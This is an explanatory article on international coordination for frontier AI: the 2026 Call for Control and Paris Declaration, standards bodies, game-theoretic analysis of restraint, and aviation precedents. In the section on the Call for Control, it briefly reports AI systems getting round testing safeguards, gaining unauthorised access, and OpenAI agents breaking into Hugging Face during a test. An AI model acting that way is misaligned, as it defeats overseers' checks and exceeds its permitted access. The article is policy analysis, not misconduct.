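# International coordination on AI: common standards, ongoing evaluation and foresight

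## What countries would coordinate, and why some of it is harder

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements governments use, often with companies and researchers, to deal with AI risks across borders. Most current proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Supporters of these proposals want common standards for testing the models, continued monitoring after release, a shared way of reporting accidents, organised efforts to anticipate AI developments, agreed thresholds for government action, and checks on whether everyone keeps their promises. Parts of this already exist in a modest form, but much of it appears only in diplomatic statements.

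Governments want to coordinate on AI because companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build the frontier models that people in nearly every country use. Rules are national, or regional in the European Union. The Norwegian or Kenyan government can regulate how a hospital in its own country uses a model, but it has little influence over how a company in California trained that model or what the company tested before release. Harm can also cross borders, as when a criminal in one country uses a model built in another to attack computers in a third.

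Existing AI rules vary widely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes them as of October 2025. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires the makers of high-risk ones to document and monitor them. The United States had no federal law for systems such as large language models. Colorado had a duty of "reasonable care" against discrimination by AI, California had about 17 narrower laws, and New York City required employers to obtain a bias audit before using automated hiring tools. Canada's national bill had died when parliament was prorogued. The paper cites datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. Most of these deal with ordinary uses such as hiring, so the totals don't show how many rules apply to frontier models, but the practical problems are similar. Companies do not know which rules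 to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Legislators have to choose between writing a better rule, which adds to the confusion, and copying an existing one, which entrenches its flaws.

### Three ways of making rules and tools fit together

Harmonisation means making the rules of different countries the same. The EU's AI Act is an example, because one text applies in all member states.

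Regulatory interoperability is less demanding. Countries keep different rules, but a company can use evidence it produced for one country to satisfy another. Suppose one country requires a developer to test a model for help with cyberattacks before release, and a second requires the same test within thirty days after release. If both regulators accept the same test report, the developer tests once and neither country has to change its deadline. Countries can arrange this through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's test results or certificates. They can also write the same standard into their laws. A standard is an agreed written specification of terms, methods or requirements, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it.

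Technical interoperability concerns systems, data formats and tools. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and is often a piece of software. If a British institute writes one and a Singaporean institute can run it unchanged on its own computers, the two have technical interoperability, though their governments may still draw opposite conclusions from the result.

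Not everyone separates harmonisation from interoperability. Faveri and colleagues treat them as effectively one concept, the simplification of a crowded field of rules, and they count the adoption of one standard by several countries as regulatory interoperability. The distinction is still worth keeping for frontier AI because some forms of coordination are politically harder than others. Harmonisation requires at least one legislature to give up its own rule, while regulatory interoperability only requires a regulator to trust someone else's evidence, and technical interoperability can start with engineers.

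### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 show what governments now want from each other. On 21 September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and leaders of other countries made a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Two months before the appeal, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The leaders made three demands, each directed at a different party.

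1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and help countries in every part of the world to obtain scientific expertise and evaluations that they can trust.
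3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so; one that did no harm is a near miss. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that triggers agreed safeguards or consultations. Verification means that others check whether a party does what it has promised.

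The leaders use their firmest wording where they have the least direct power. They want testing to be "mandatory" but address that demand to companies, and only a legislature or regulator can make a test mandatory for an unwilling company. They ask only for exploration of the new institution, which would require states themselves to act.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the Finnish-language announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two of the 22 were from Finland, and another was Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as President of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, the Dutch government published a list of 21 countries and the Commission, according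 to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on it. The United Kingdom was absent even though Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the coming British presidency of the G20.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which companies joined governments in signing what is known as both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It contains three commitments and is longer and more detailed than the Call for Control, which the signatories cite as part of their groundwork.

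The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and tools. They single out dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. They see a role for existing bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results.

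The commitment on responsibility contains most of what companies promise. All signatories agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use as well as after release. They acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but they promise no particular remedy. The promise to support independent evaluators applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". It therefore requires nothing new of a company that already lets outsiders test its models, and a company that does not could argue that refusing is its existing practice.

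The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They call rapid alert systems essential and see value in classifying incidents the same way. On a standing mechanism for cooperation between governments and companies, they propose only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments do promise secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Developers must have a means of shutting a model down, but the declaration does not state what finding would oblige them to use it. Under the earlier Frontier Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, each company sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the Paris declaration does not change that. Two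 companies can both honour the declaration and stop at very different points, or one of them may not stop at all. In the declaration's defence, it would have been hard to agree on a limit in November 2026 without an accepted way to measure risk, which the commitment on evaluation is an attempt to establish.

Two published lists differ on how many governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four civil society signatories. The list published by the Government of the Netherlands on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and omits Sakana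 AI, leaving nine companies.

Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta also stayed out, Stanciuc reported, and no Chinese developer is on either government's list. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control in September appear among the nine on the Dutch list; Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore do not. Both texts remain open to new signatures, so those missing may have delayed rather than refused.

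The published versions differ on verification. In the Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgent in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The version from the Prime Minister of Canada omits the last two words, though it may be an earlier draft. Even in the fuller versions, none of the three commitments provides for one state to check another.

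### Agreeing on a format

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why some of these promises are much easier to keep than others. For example, two countries might each have to choose a format for testing frontier models. Each would prefer to keep its own format so that it doesn't have to rewrite its software, but both care more about getting results they can compare. In the table, the first number in each cell is the benefit to Country 1 and the second is the benefit to Country 2. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

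| | Country 2 adopts format A | Country 2 adopts format B |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 adopts format A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 adopts format B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game. Suppose both countries have adopted format A. Country 2 would have preferred B, but if it switches alone, its benefit falls from 2 to 0, so it stays. For the same reason, Country 1 stays if both have adopted B. Either agreement is self-enforcing, so neither country needs inspectors or penalties to hold the other to it.

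Reaching agreement can still be slow, because each side gains by holding out for its own format. If the two must choose at the same moment without talking, another equilibrium is for each to pick its own format with probability 3/5. They then match only 12 times in 25, and each has an expected benefit of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's format. A meeting, a respected technical body or a country that moves early can prevent this loss, and none of these needs the power to punish.

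### Agreeing to hold back

Now suppose the same two countries are considering whether to delay their most capable models until the models pass agreed safety tests. Both would be safer if both waited, but a country that goes ahead while the other waits gains a commercial and military lead.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Country 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

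This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Country 2 shows restraint, Country 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint too. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Country 1 does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for Country 2. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Signing a declaration doesn't change the payoffs, so a promise alone does not solve the problem.

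What can solve it is a sufficient chance of being caught, together with a sufficient loss when that happens. Write *p* for the chance that others detect a breach, *L* for what the defector then loses, and *g* for what it gains by defecting. Restraint holds only if

*p* × *L* > *g*

In the table, *g* is 1, the difference between 4 and 3. Suppose that detection ends the agreement and both countries race for the next five years. The defector loses 1 in each of those years, the difference between 3 and 2, so *L* is 5 and the chance of detection has to exceed 20%. If the agreement would recover after two years, the chance has to exceed 50%. If it would recover after one year, even certain detection would not make restraint the better choice. Slow detection also raises the required chance. A country that can cheat for three years before anyone could notice gains 3, so with *L* at 5 the required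 chance rises from 20% to 60%.

The calculation assumes that others can still impose the loss when they discover the breach. This is doubtful for AI, though not for, say, fishing quotas. If a more capable model helps its owner build the next one faster, a short period of cheating could produce a lasting lead. Then *g* is large, and *L* may be small because the defector no longer depends much on the others' goodwill.

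The 4 in the table is based on the assumption that a country can win a race and enjoy the result. A government that expects a race to end in a loss of control that also harms the winner might value racing alone at 2 instead. If both governments see it this way, neither is tempted to cheat a partner who is sure to comply. Each might still race out of fear that the other will, because with these numbers a country does better to restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is above one half. Verification would still be useful, but more for reassurance than for deterrence. Which of the two situations governments are in depends partly on how dangerous they believe frontier models to be, and they disagree about that.

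### Where the promises of 2026 belong

In both texts, the parts that are easier to coordinate are those where a party that breaks the agreement mainly harms itself, rather than gaining at the others' expense.

| Part of the texts | Kind of problem | What a party gains by departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Common technical standards and evaluation tools (both texts) | Coordination | Very little; its results are no longer comparable |
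| Standardised format for published findings (Paris Declaration) | Coordination | Very little |
| Common classification of incidents (Paris Declaration) | Coordination | Very little |
| Mandatory testing before release (Call for Control) | Restraint | An earlier release |
| Compliance with strict safety standards (Paris Declaration) | Restraint | Lower costs and faster development |
| Pausing or shutting down a model (Paris Declaration) | Restraint | Continued progress while others wait |

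Several commitments combine pure coordination with obligations that countries have reason to avoid. Countries can agree fairly easily on what an incident report should look like, but filing one is harder because the company or country that reports bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while everyone else gets the lesson. Each would like to read the others' reports and keep its own private. Publishing evaluation findings has the same difficulty, and the exception for sensitive findings lets each signatory decide what to withhold. Standards also stop being a matter of pure coordination once they include a pass mark. A shared method for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack is easy to accept, but a rule against selling models that score above a certain level is much harder.

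The capability thresholds in the Call for Control are also only partly a matter of coordination. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is coordination, because everyone benefits from an agreed signal and meeting place. But the states would then probably ask each other for restraint, which is harder, and the leaders wrote nothing about that.

Other parts of the texts could make restraint more stable without themselves promising it. Independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers raise *p*. Clear liability for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, would raise *L*, and governments in Paris recognised the need for it. A new institution to verify compliance might raise both, if states ever create one. The demand that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation fits neither game very well. It is largely a request that countries with the expertise help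 those without it, although a government that can judge a test result for itself has more reason to accept a common standard.

The gaps in the lists of signatories therefore matter more for some promises than for others. A group of nine states can adopt a common test format and benefit from it at once, and other countries have good reason to join later because the format becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Promises of restraint do not attract new members in this way. While the United States, China, Google and Meta remain outside, the companies that signed in Paris face competitors that made no promises there, and every delay the signatories accept gives those competitors time to catch up or pull ahead.

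## Common standards and accepting another country's tests

Common standards let a government rely on tests someone else ran. If 20 countries each test the same ten frontier models, developers and regulators go through 200 rounds of testing. If every country accepts the others' results, ten rounds are enough, and a government without its own laboratory can still find out what a model can do.

International agreements on common standards are much older than AI. In the 1850s, clerks at some European borders copied out telegrams by hand and passed them to the neighbouring country's operators, because the two networks didn't connect. In May 1865, 20 European states signed the International Telegraph Convention in Paris, which settled common equipment, operating rules and charges. They had little reason to cheat, since a telegraph line is less useful if it stops at the border. A shared AI test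 requires more trust because, while a telegraph operator soon learns whether a message has arrived, a regulator can't tell from a foreign test report alone whether the laboratory did its work properly.

### From agreed terms to acceptance abroad

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell access to a model in Kenya, and a laboratory in Singapore has already tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks. Before the Kenyan regulator can use that result, Kenya and Singapore need agreed terms, a shared test method, a competent tester, a clear certificate and a legal basis for accepting it.

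Agreed terms ensure both sides are talking about the same product. The Singaporean laboratory may have tested the bare model, while Kenyan customers will get it connected to a web browser and a tool for running code. If both countries write "the model", the Kenyan regulator will approve a product nobody tested. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022, defines basic AI terms, but it predates much of the vocabulary of frontier testing.

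The test method specifies which version of the model the laboratory examines, which tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a frontier assessment report should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the techniques used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. If the method leaves these choices open, two laboratories may report success rates of 40% and 60% for the same model, and the regulator can't tell which figure to believe.

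Accreditation is formal confirmation that a testing body is competent. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and independence, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and since 2001 a worldwide arrangement has helped laboratories accredited in one country get their results accepted in others. If twenty countries instead made agreements in pairs, they would need 190. Without accreditation, a developer can look for the most lenient laboratory, and a regulator abroad will struggle to tell that laboratory from a strict one.

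ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit how companies manage AI, but little comparable exists for laboratories that test models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls third-party checking against standards "a critical missing trust layer".

A certificate records what the tester examined, against which standard, on what date and under what conditions. Without one, the Kenyan regulator has to work through the full technical report and guess whether the result still applies after the company updates the model. But certificates can mislead people who don't check their scope. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risks, not that any particular model passed a safety test.

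Finally, the Kenyan regulator needs legal permission to accept foreign evidence and enough confidence in it to use it. Building that confidence can take much longer than signing an agreement. In 1998 the European Union and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration began to rely on European inspectors under the agreement only in 2017, after assessing the first national authorities. It finished assessing all 28 EU countries in 2019. In the meantime both sides often inspected the same factories.

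Under the EU's AI Act, a testing body outside the EU can certify high-risk AI systems if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. Such agreements don't help much with frontier models. The Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be certified before release, so there is no European certificate for another country to recognise.

### How SC 42 writes a standard

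The main international committee for AI standards is Subcommittee 42, or SC 42. It is part of a joint committee of two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. Companies have no vote, but they send employees to the national committees that decide how each country votes and to the international working groups that write the standards.

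A standard normally goes through five stages.

1. A national body or another authorised group proposes a project. Members vote on it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them normally have to promise experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, and the working group revises it until there is consensus, meaning that no important party maintains sustained opposition to a substantial point.
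4. National bodies vote on the revised text.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a further vote, and review it at least every five years.

To pass the main vote, a standard needs approval from at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. SC 42 has 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). If only those members voted and none abstained, 13 countries could block a standard that the other 35 supported. Neither the United States nor China can block one without persuading other countries.

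The whole process commonly takes about three years. Using the resulting standard is voluntary, though trade law adds some indirect pressure. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. But that rule applies to goods, and it is unsettled how far the rule covers a model that customers use over the internet.

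### Legal force in the EU and the United States

The EU has a formal process for connecting standards to law. Parliament and the member states write general requirements into an act, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard that sets out the technical detail. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes it, and the Commission checks it against the act. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

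Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to show for itself that the method satisfies the law. That can be expensive, especially for a small company, so following the standard is often close to compulsory in practice.

The scope of the European committee JTC 21 includes considering whether to adopt SC 42's standards, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. Some of these standards fit EU law poorly. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI risks in light of its own objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard on quality management. So even where an international standard exists, companies may have to follow a European one as well.

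European work on standards for high-risk AI systems is far behind schedule, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) shows. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management, but the rest were still in development.

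In May 2026 Parliament and the member states postponed the law's rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It instead refers developers to a Code of Practice, which it describes as a practical compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards. But according to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code therefore has useful evidence of compliance, but weaker legal protection than a standard would provide.

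The United States relies more on voluntary standards. Private organisations write most American standards, and a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use them where practical instead of writing their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A voluntary standard can still gain legal force when a government agency includes it in a contract, a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, or a state law refers to it. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 if they also found and corrected their violations.

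American practice on frontier models depends largely on agreements between companies and the government. OpenAI notes in its proposal for a federal framework that developers have accepted voluntary White House commitments and work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, on testing before release. These arrangements can change quickly because nobody has to wait for a committee. But a company can leave just as quickly, so a foreign regulator has no guarantee that next year's model will go through the same tests.

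### What four countries have in common

The differences between countries go beyond Europe and the United States. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, compares AI governance in the United Kingdom, South Korea, China and Singapore across self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. For each country, it covers the aims of the rules, the regulators, ethical principles, binding measures, frameworks for particular uses, technical standards and main risks.

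The report finds that the countries agree most on general direction. It describes a growing international consensus and a shift from governing by principles alone towards rules based on evidence and outcomes. But countries can agree on wording and still disagree on substance. Chin and colleagues note that terms such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions, and that their interpretation varies with law and culture.

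The four countries' main instruments also had very different legal force when the team finished its work in October 2025.

| Country | Main approach to AI in October 2025 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China | Rules for generative AI services, with security assessment and registration for many public services | Binding |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 | Binding from January 2026 |
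| Singapore | Governance frameworks and a testing toolkit, AI Verify | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | General principles that existing regulators apply in their own sectors | Mostly no new legal duties |

The report recommends more similar liability rules for self-driving vehicles, dedicated standards for AI in education, further protection for data that crosses borders, and compatible security standards. A shared technical test may not be enough when liability rules differ. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and an authorised company is responsible instead. Another country could accept every British test of the car and still hold the driver responsible.

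Chin and colleagues propose a method for when nobody knows whether two countries' ethical requirements really differ. The developer discloses how it designed the system and how the system operates. Each institution then compares those facts with its own principles, so the countries share evidence but make their own judgements. The report classes this as ethical interoperability. It also argues that legal interoperability deserves more attention as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation.

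Sharing evidence would not work for every test. A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, and the first group includes content that violates "core socialist values". A British regulator has no use for a test result for that risk, but it might well use a Chinese result on whether a model writes malicious software. It is therefore more realistic for countries to accept each other's results on individual tests than each other's whole approvals.

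SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the report. Researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, prepared the Chinese part, and specialists from each of the other countries wrote the part on their own country. A more important limitation is that the report looks at self-driving cars and classroom software, which provide little evidence about whether these four governments could accept each other's tests of a frontier model's ability to help with biological weapons.

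### Proposals from OpenAI, the Appia Foundation and China

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* deals directly with frontier models. OpenAI published it on 21 September 2026, the day of the Call for Control and two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the UN Security Council. The paper asks the United States to lead other countries in developing global standards, with special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next generation of AI.

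Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes how this would work. CAISI and national industry bodies would coordinate the writing of standards, building on the AI safety institutes of countries such as Japan, Kenya, India and the United Kingdom. Developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics would contribute. The standards could cover three subjects:

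- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much of a company's research AI does without people
- how people should oversee automated research, and which processes should lead to immediate human review
- how to classify and report incidents, with common severity levels

Each government would decide whether to write the standards into its own law. The standards themselves "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". This makes the proposal easier to accept, because no state has to give up authority and no company risks losing permission to release a model. It also limits what the standards could achieve on their own. Governments could use a common measure of automated research to see how far a company has gone, but someone would still have to decide when the company should stop.

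OpenAI points to aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards and keep national authority. The comparison holds for national authority, but aviation also has compulsory approval, so an airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until an authority has certified the design. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is closer to aviation in this respect. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan for a federal framework could not block deployment.

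The Appia Foundation aims to provide the step between a published standard and a usable test result. Its host is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, and OpenAI helped to found it. Appia plans to write open, modular specifications that turn the general language of international standards into criteria an outside assessor can check. For instance, a standard might require "appropriate" access controls, and a specification would list the evidence an assessor should ask for.

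The modular design matters because several companies usually contribute to one AI product. A Norwegian firm that builds hospital software on an American model could reuse the developer's evidence about the model and pay only for tests of what it added. That would save money if the evidence is reliable and hospital use doesn't change the model's behaviour in ways the original tests missed. But Appia cannot make a regulator accept the result. And because assessors would examine the models of a company that co-founded Appia, outsiders need to be able to see who writes the criteria.

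Chinese leaders also argue for common standards, but through different institutions. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that global AI governance was fragmented and that countries' regulatory ideas and rules differed widely, and he called for a framework with broad consensus. In an action plan released at the same conference, the Chinese government urged national standards bodies to work through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and to speed up standards on safety, industry and ethics. It also stressed the participation of developing countries.

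OpenAI and the Chinese government agree on much of the technical case but disagree on who should convene the work. Constantin does not list China among the countries whose institutes are in OpenAI's plan. An American-led process might move faster with a smaller group, but China would have little reason to adopt standards it did not help to write. The United States and China are already voting members of SC 42, where they could settle terms and report formats even if they never agree on a pass mark.

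### Speed, company influence and poorer countries

Critics say that AI standards take too long, and the first European standard supports this criticism, since it came 41 months after the Commission requested it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), European standards take six years on average, and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to reduce this to four. Even at that rate, a standard begun that month would be finished in October 2030, long after any particular benchmarks it named had gone out of date.

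Standards can stay current for longer if they set requirements for things that change slowly. A rule that every report must name the model version, the tools and the number of attempts should last for years, while a technical group replaces the test questions every few months. The Commission's proposal would also allow companies to use interim results of standards work as evidence, and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when a standard is not ready. Common specifications are quicker to produce because they require less consensus, but they may be less acceptable abroad for the same reason. Shorter deadlines also favour organisations that can assign staff to a draft full time.

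Critics also complain that large companies write the rules for their own products. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of JTC 21. It found that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025). In its questions to the Commission, the group put academia at 16% and civil society at 9%, or about 13 people. The European Commission (2025) replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the work much more closely than usual.

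The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. When opening the inquiry in September 2025, the Ombudsman observed that the Commission had denied responsibility for the process and its outcomes, which seemed hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and acknowledging that the Commission had taken concrete steps. The Ombudsman still asked the Commission to ensure more openness in the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

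The campaigners' figures show who took part in the drafting, but they don't show that the resulting text is weak. The 55% includes small firms and consultants as well as the largest technology companies, and national delegations, not individual participants, cast the final votes. Still, participants influence a technical text most while they are writing it, and 13 people from civil society cannot follow every working group. The imbalance matters more in the EU than in the United States because a harmonised standard changes a company's legal position.

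A similar dispute has begun over frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but an expensive test that OpenAI can easily afford could keep a smaller rival out of the market.

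The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. OpenAI has promised to build a voluntary effort on standards "with or without government support". An AI body without government support would have neither compulsory membership nor a public supervisor, the two features that limit self-interest at FINRA.

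Cost gives poorer countries a further reason for concern. SC 42 has 48 fully participating countries, while the ITU has 194 member states. Paying experts to spend years on drafts and meetings costs far more than joining. ISO also sells most of its standards, so reading them can cost money. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards, but that ruling does not make international standards free elsewhere.

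Countries that can't afford their own testing laboratories can benefit most from accepting foreign tests, but those tests may not cover their circumstances. For example, a laboratory may check a model's safeguards only in English and Chinese, while most users in the country that accepts the result speak Swahili. Paying for a few experts from such countries to join the working groups would cost far less than building a national laboratory in each, and would give them a chance to have their languages and uses included in the test method.

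### Aviation and the duty to report differences

Aviation shows how countries can combine common standards with national authority. In December 1944, 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. It led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. The convention confirms that each state has full sovereignty over its own airspace and sets out what states owe each other.

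ICAO's 36-state Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote on subjects such as pilot licences, aircraft design and accident investigation. Each ICAO member state puts them into national law and enforces them through its own authority. In return, the other member states must recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

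Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that can't or won't follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the differences between its own practice and the standard. When ICAO changes a standard, a state that does not adapt its rules has 60 days to give notice, and ICAO then informs the other states. This lets countries see where they differ without forcing them all to adopt the same rule. The weakness is that states report on themselves, and many have done so late or incompletely.

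An AI agreement could easily adopt this duty. If the common standard called for testing models before release, a country that tested them only afterward would have to state the difference in a public register. A regulator elsewhere could then accept the country's test method and ignore its timing. The register would also make it harder for countries to claim they follow a standard when they follow only part of it.

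For decades nobody checked systematically whether states did what they had told ICAO. ICAO began mandatory audits in 1999. Its auditors check whether each national authority has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, and the power to correct the problems those inspectors find. They do not audit individual airlines. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but it can publish a serious safety concern, which other states can act on.

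Thailand felt the effects in June 2015, when ICAO publicly flagged the country because auditors had found serious problems in how its authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the United States, which runs its own assessments of foreign authorities, lowered Thailand's rating, barring its airlines from opening new routes to American airports. ICAO lifted its flag in 2017, but the United States didn't restore the higher rating until 2025. The audit worked because other countries could block flights that Thailand's airlines wanted to add.

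### The Boeing 737 MAX

An audit of this kind assesses whether an authority is generally competent, so it can miss a bad decision about one aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest example. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a single sensor gave it false readings, and the pilots could not regain control.

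The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design in March 2017. Following a long-established practice, it had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speed and move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned. The company did not present the revised system to the FAA as a single function with its full consequences. In 2019 a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

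Other countries then relied on the FAA. Under agreements between authorities, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft does most of the certification, and importing countries focus their own checks on selected points. This normally saves a lot of work, but in this case the importing countries were relying on an American review with a gap they didn't know about.

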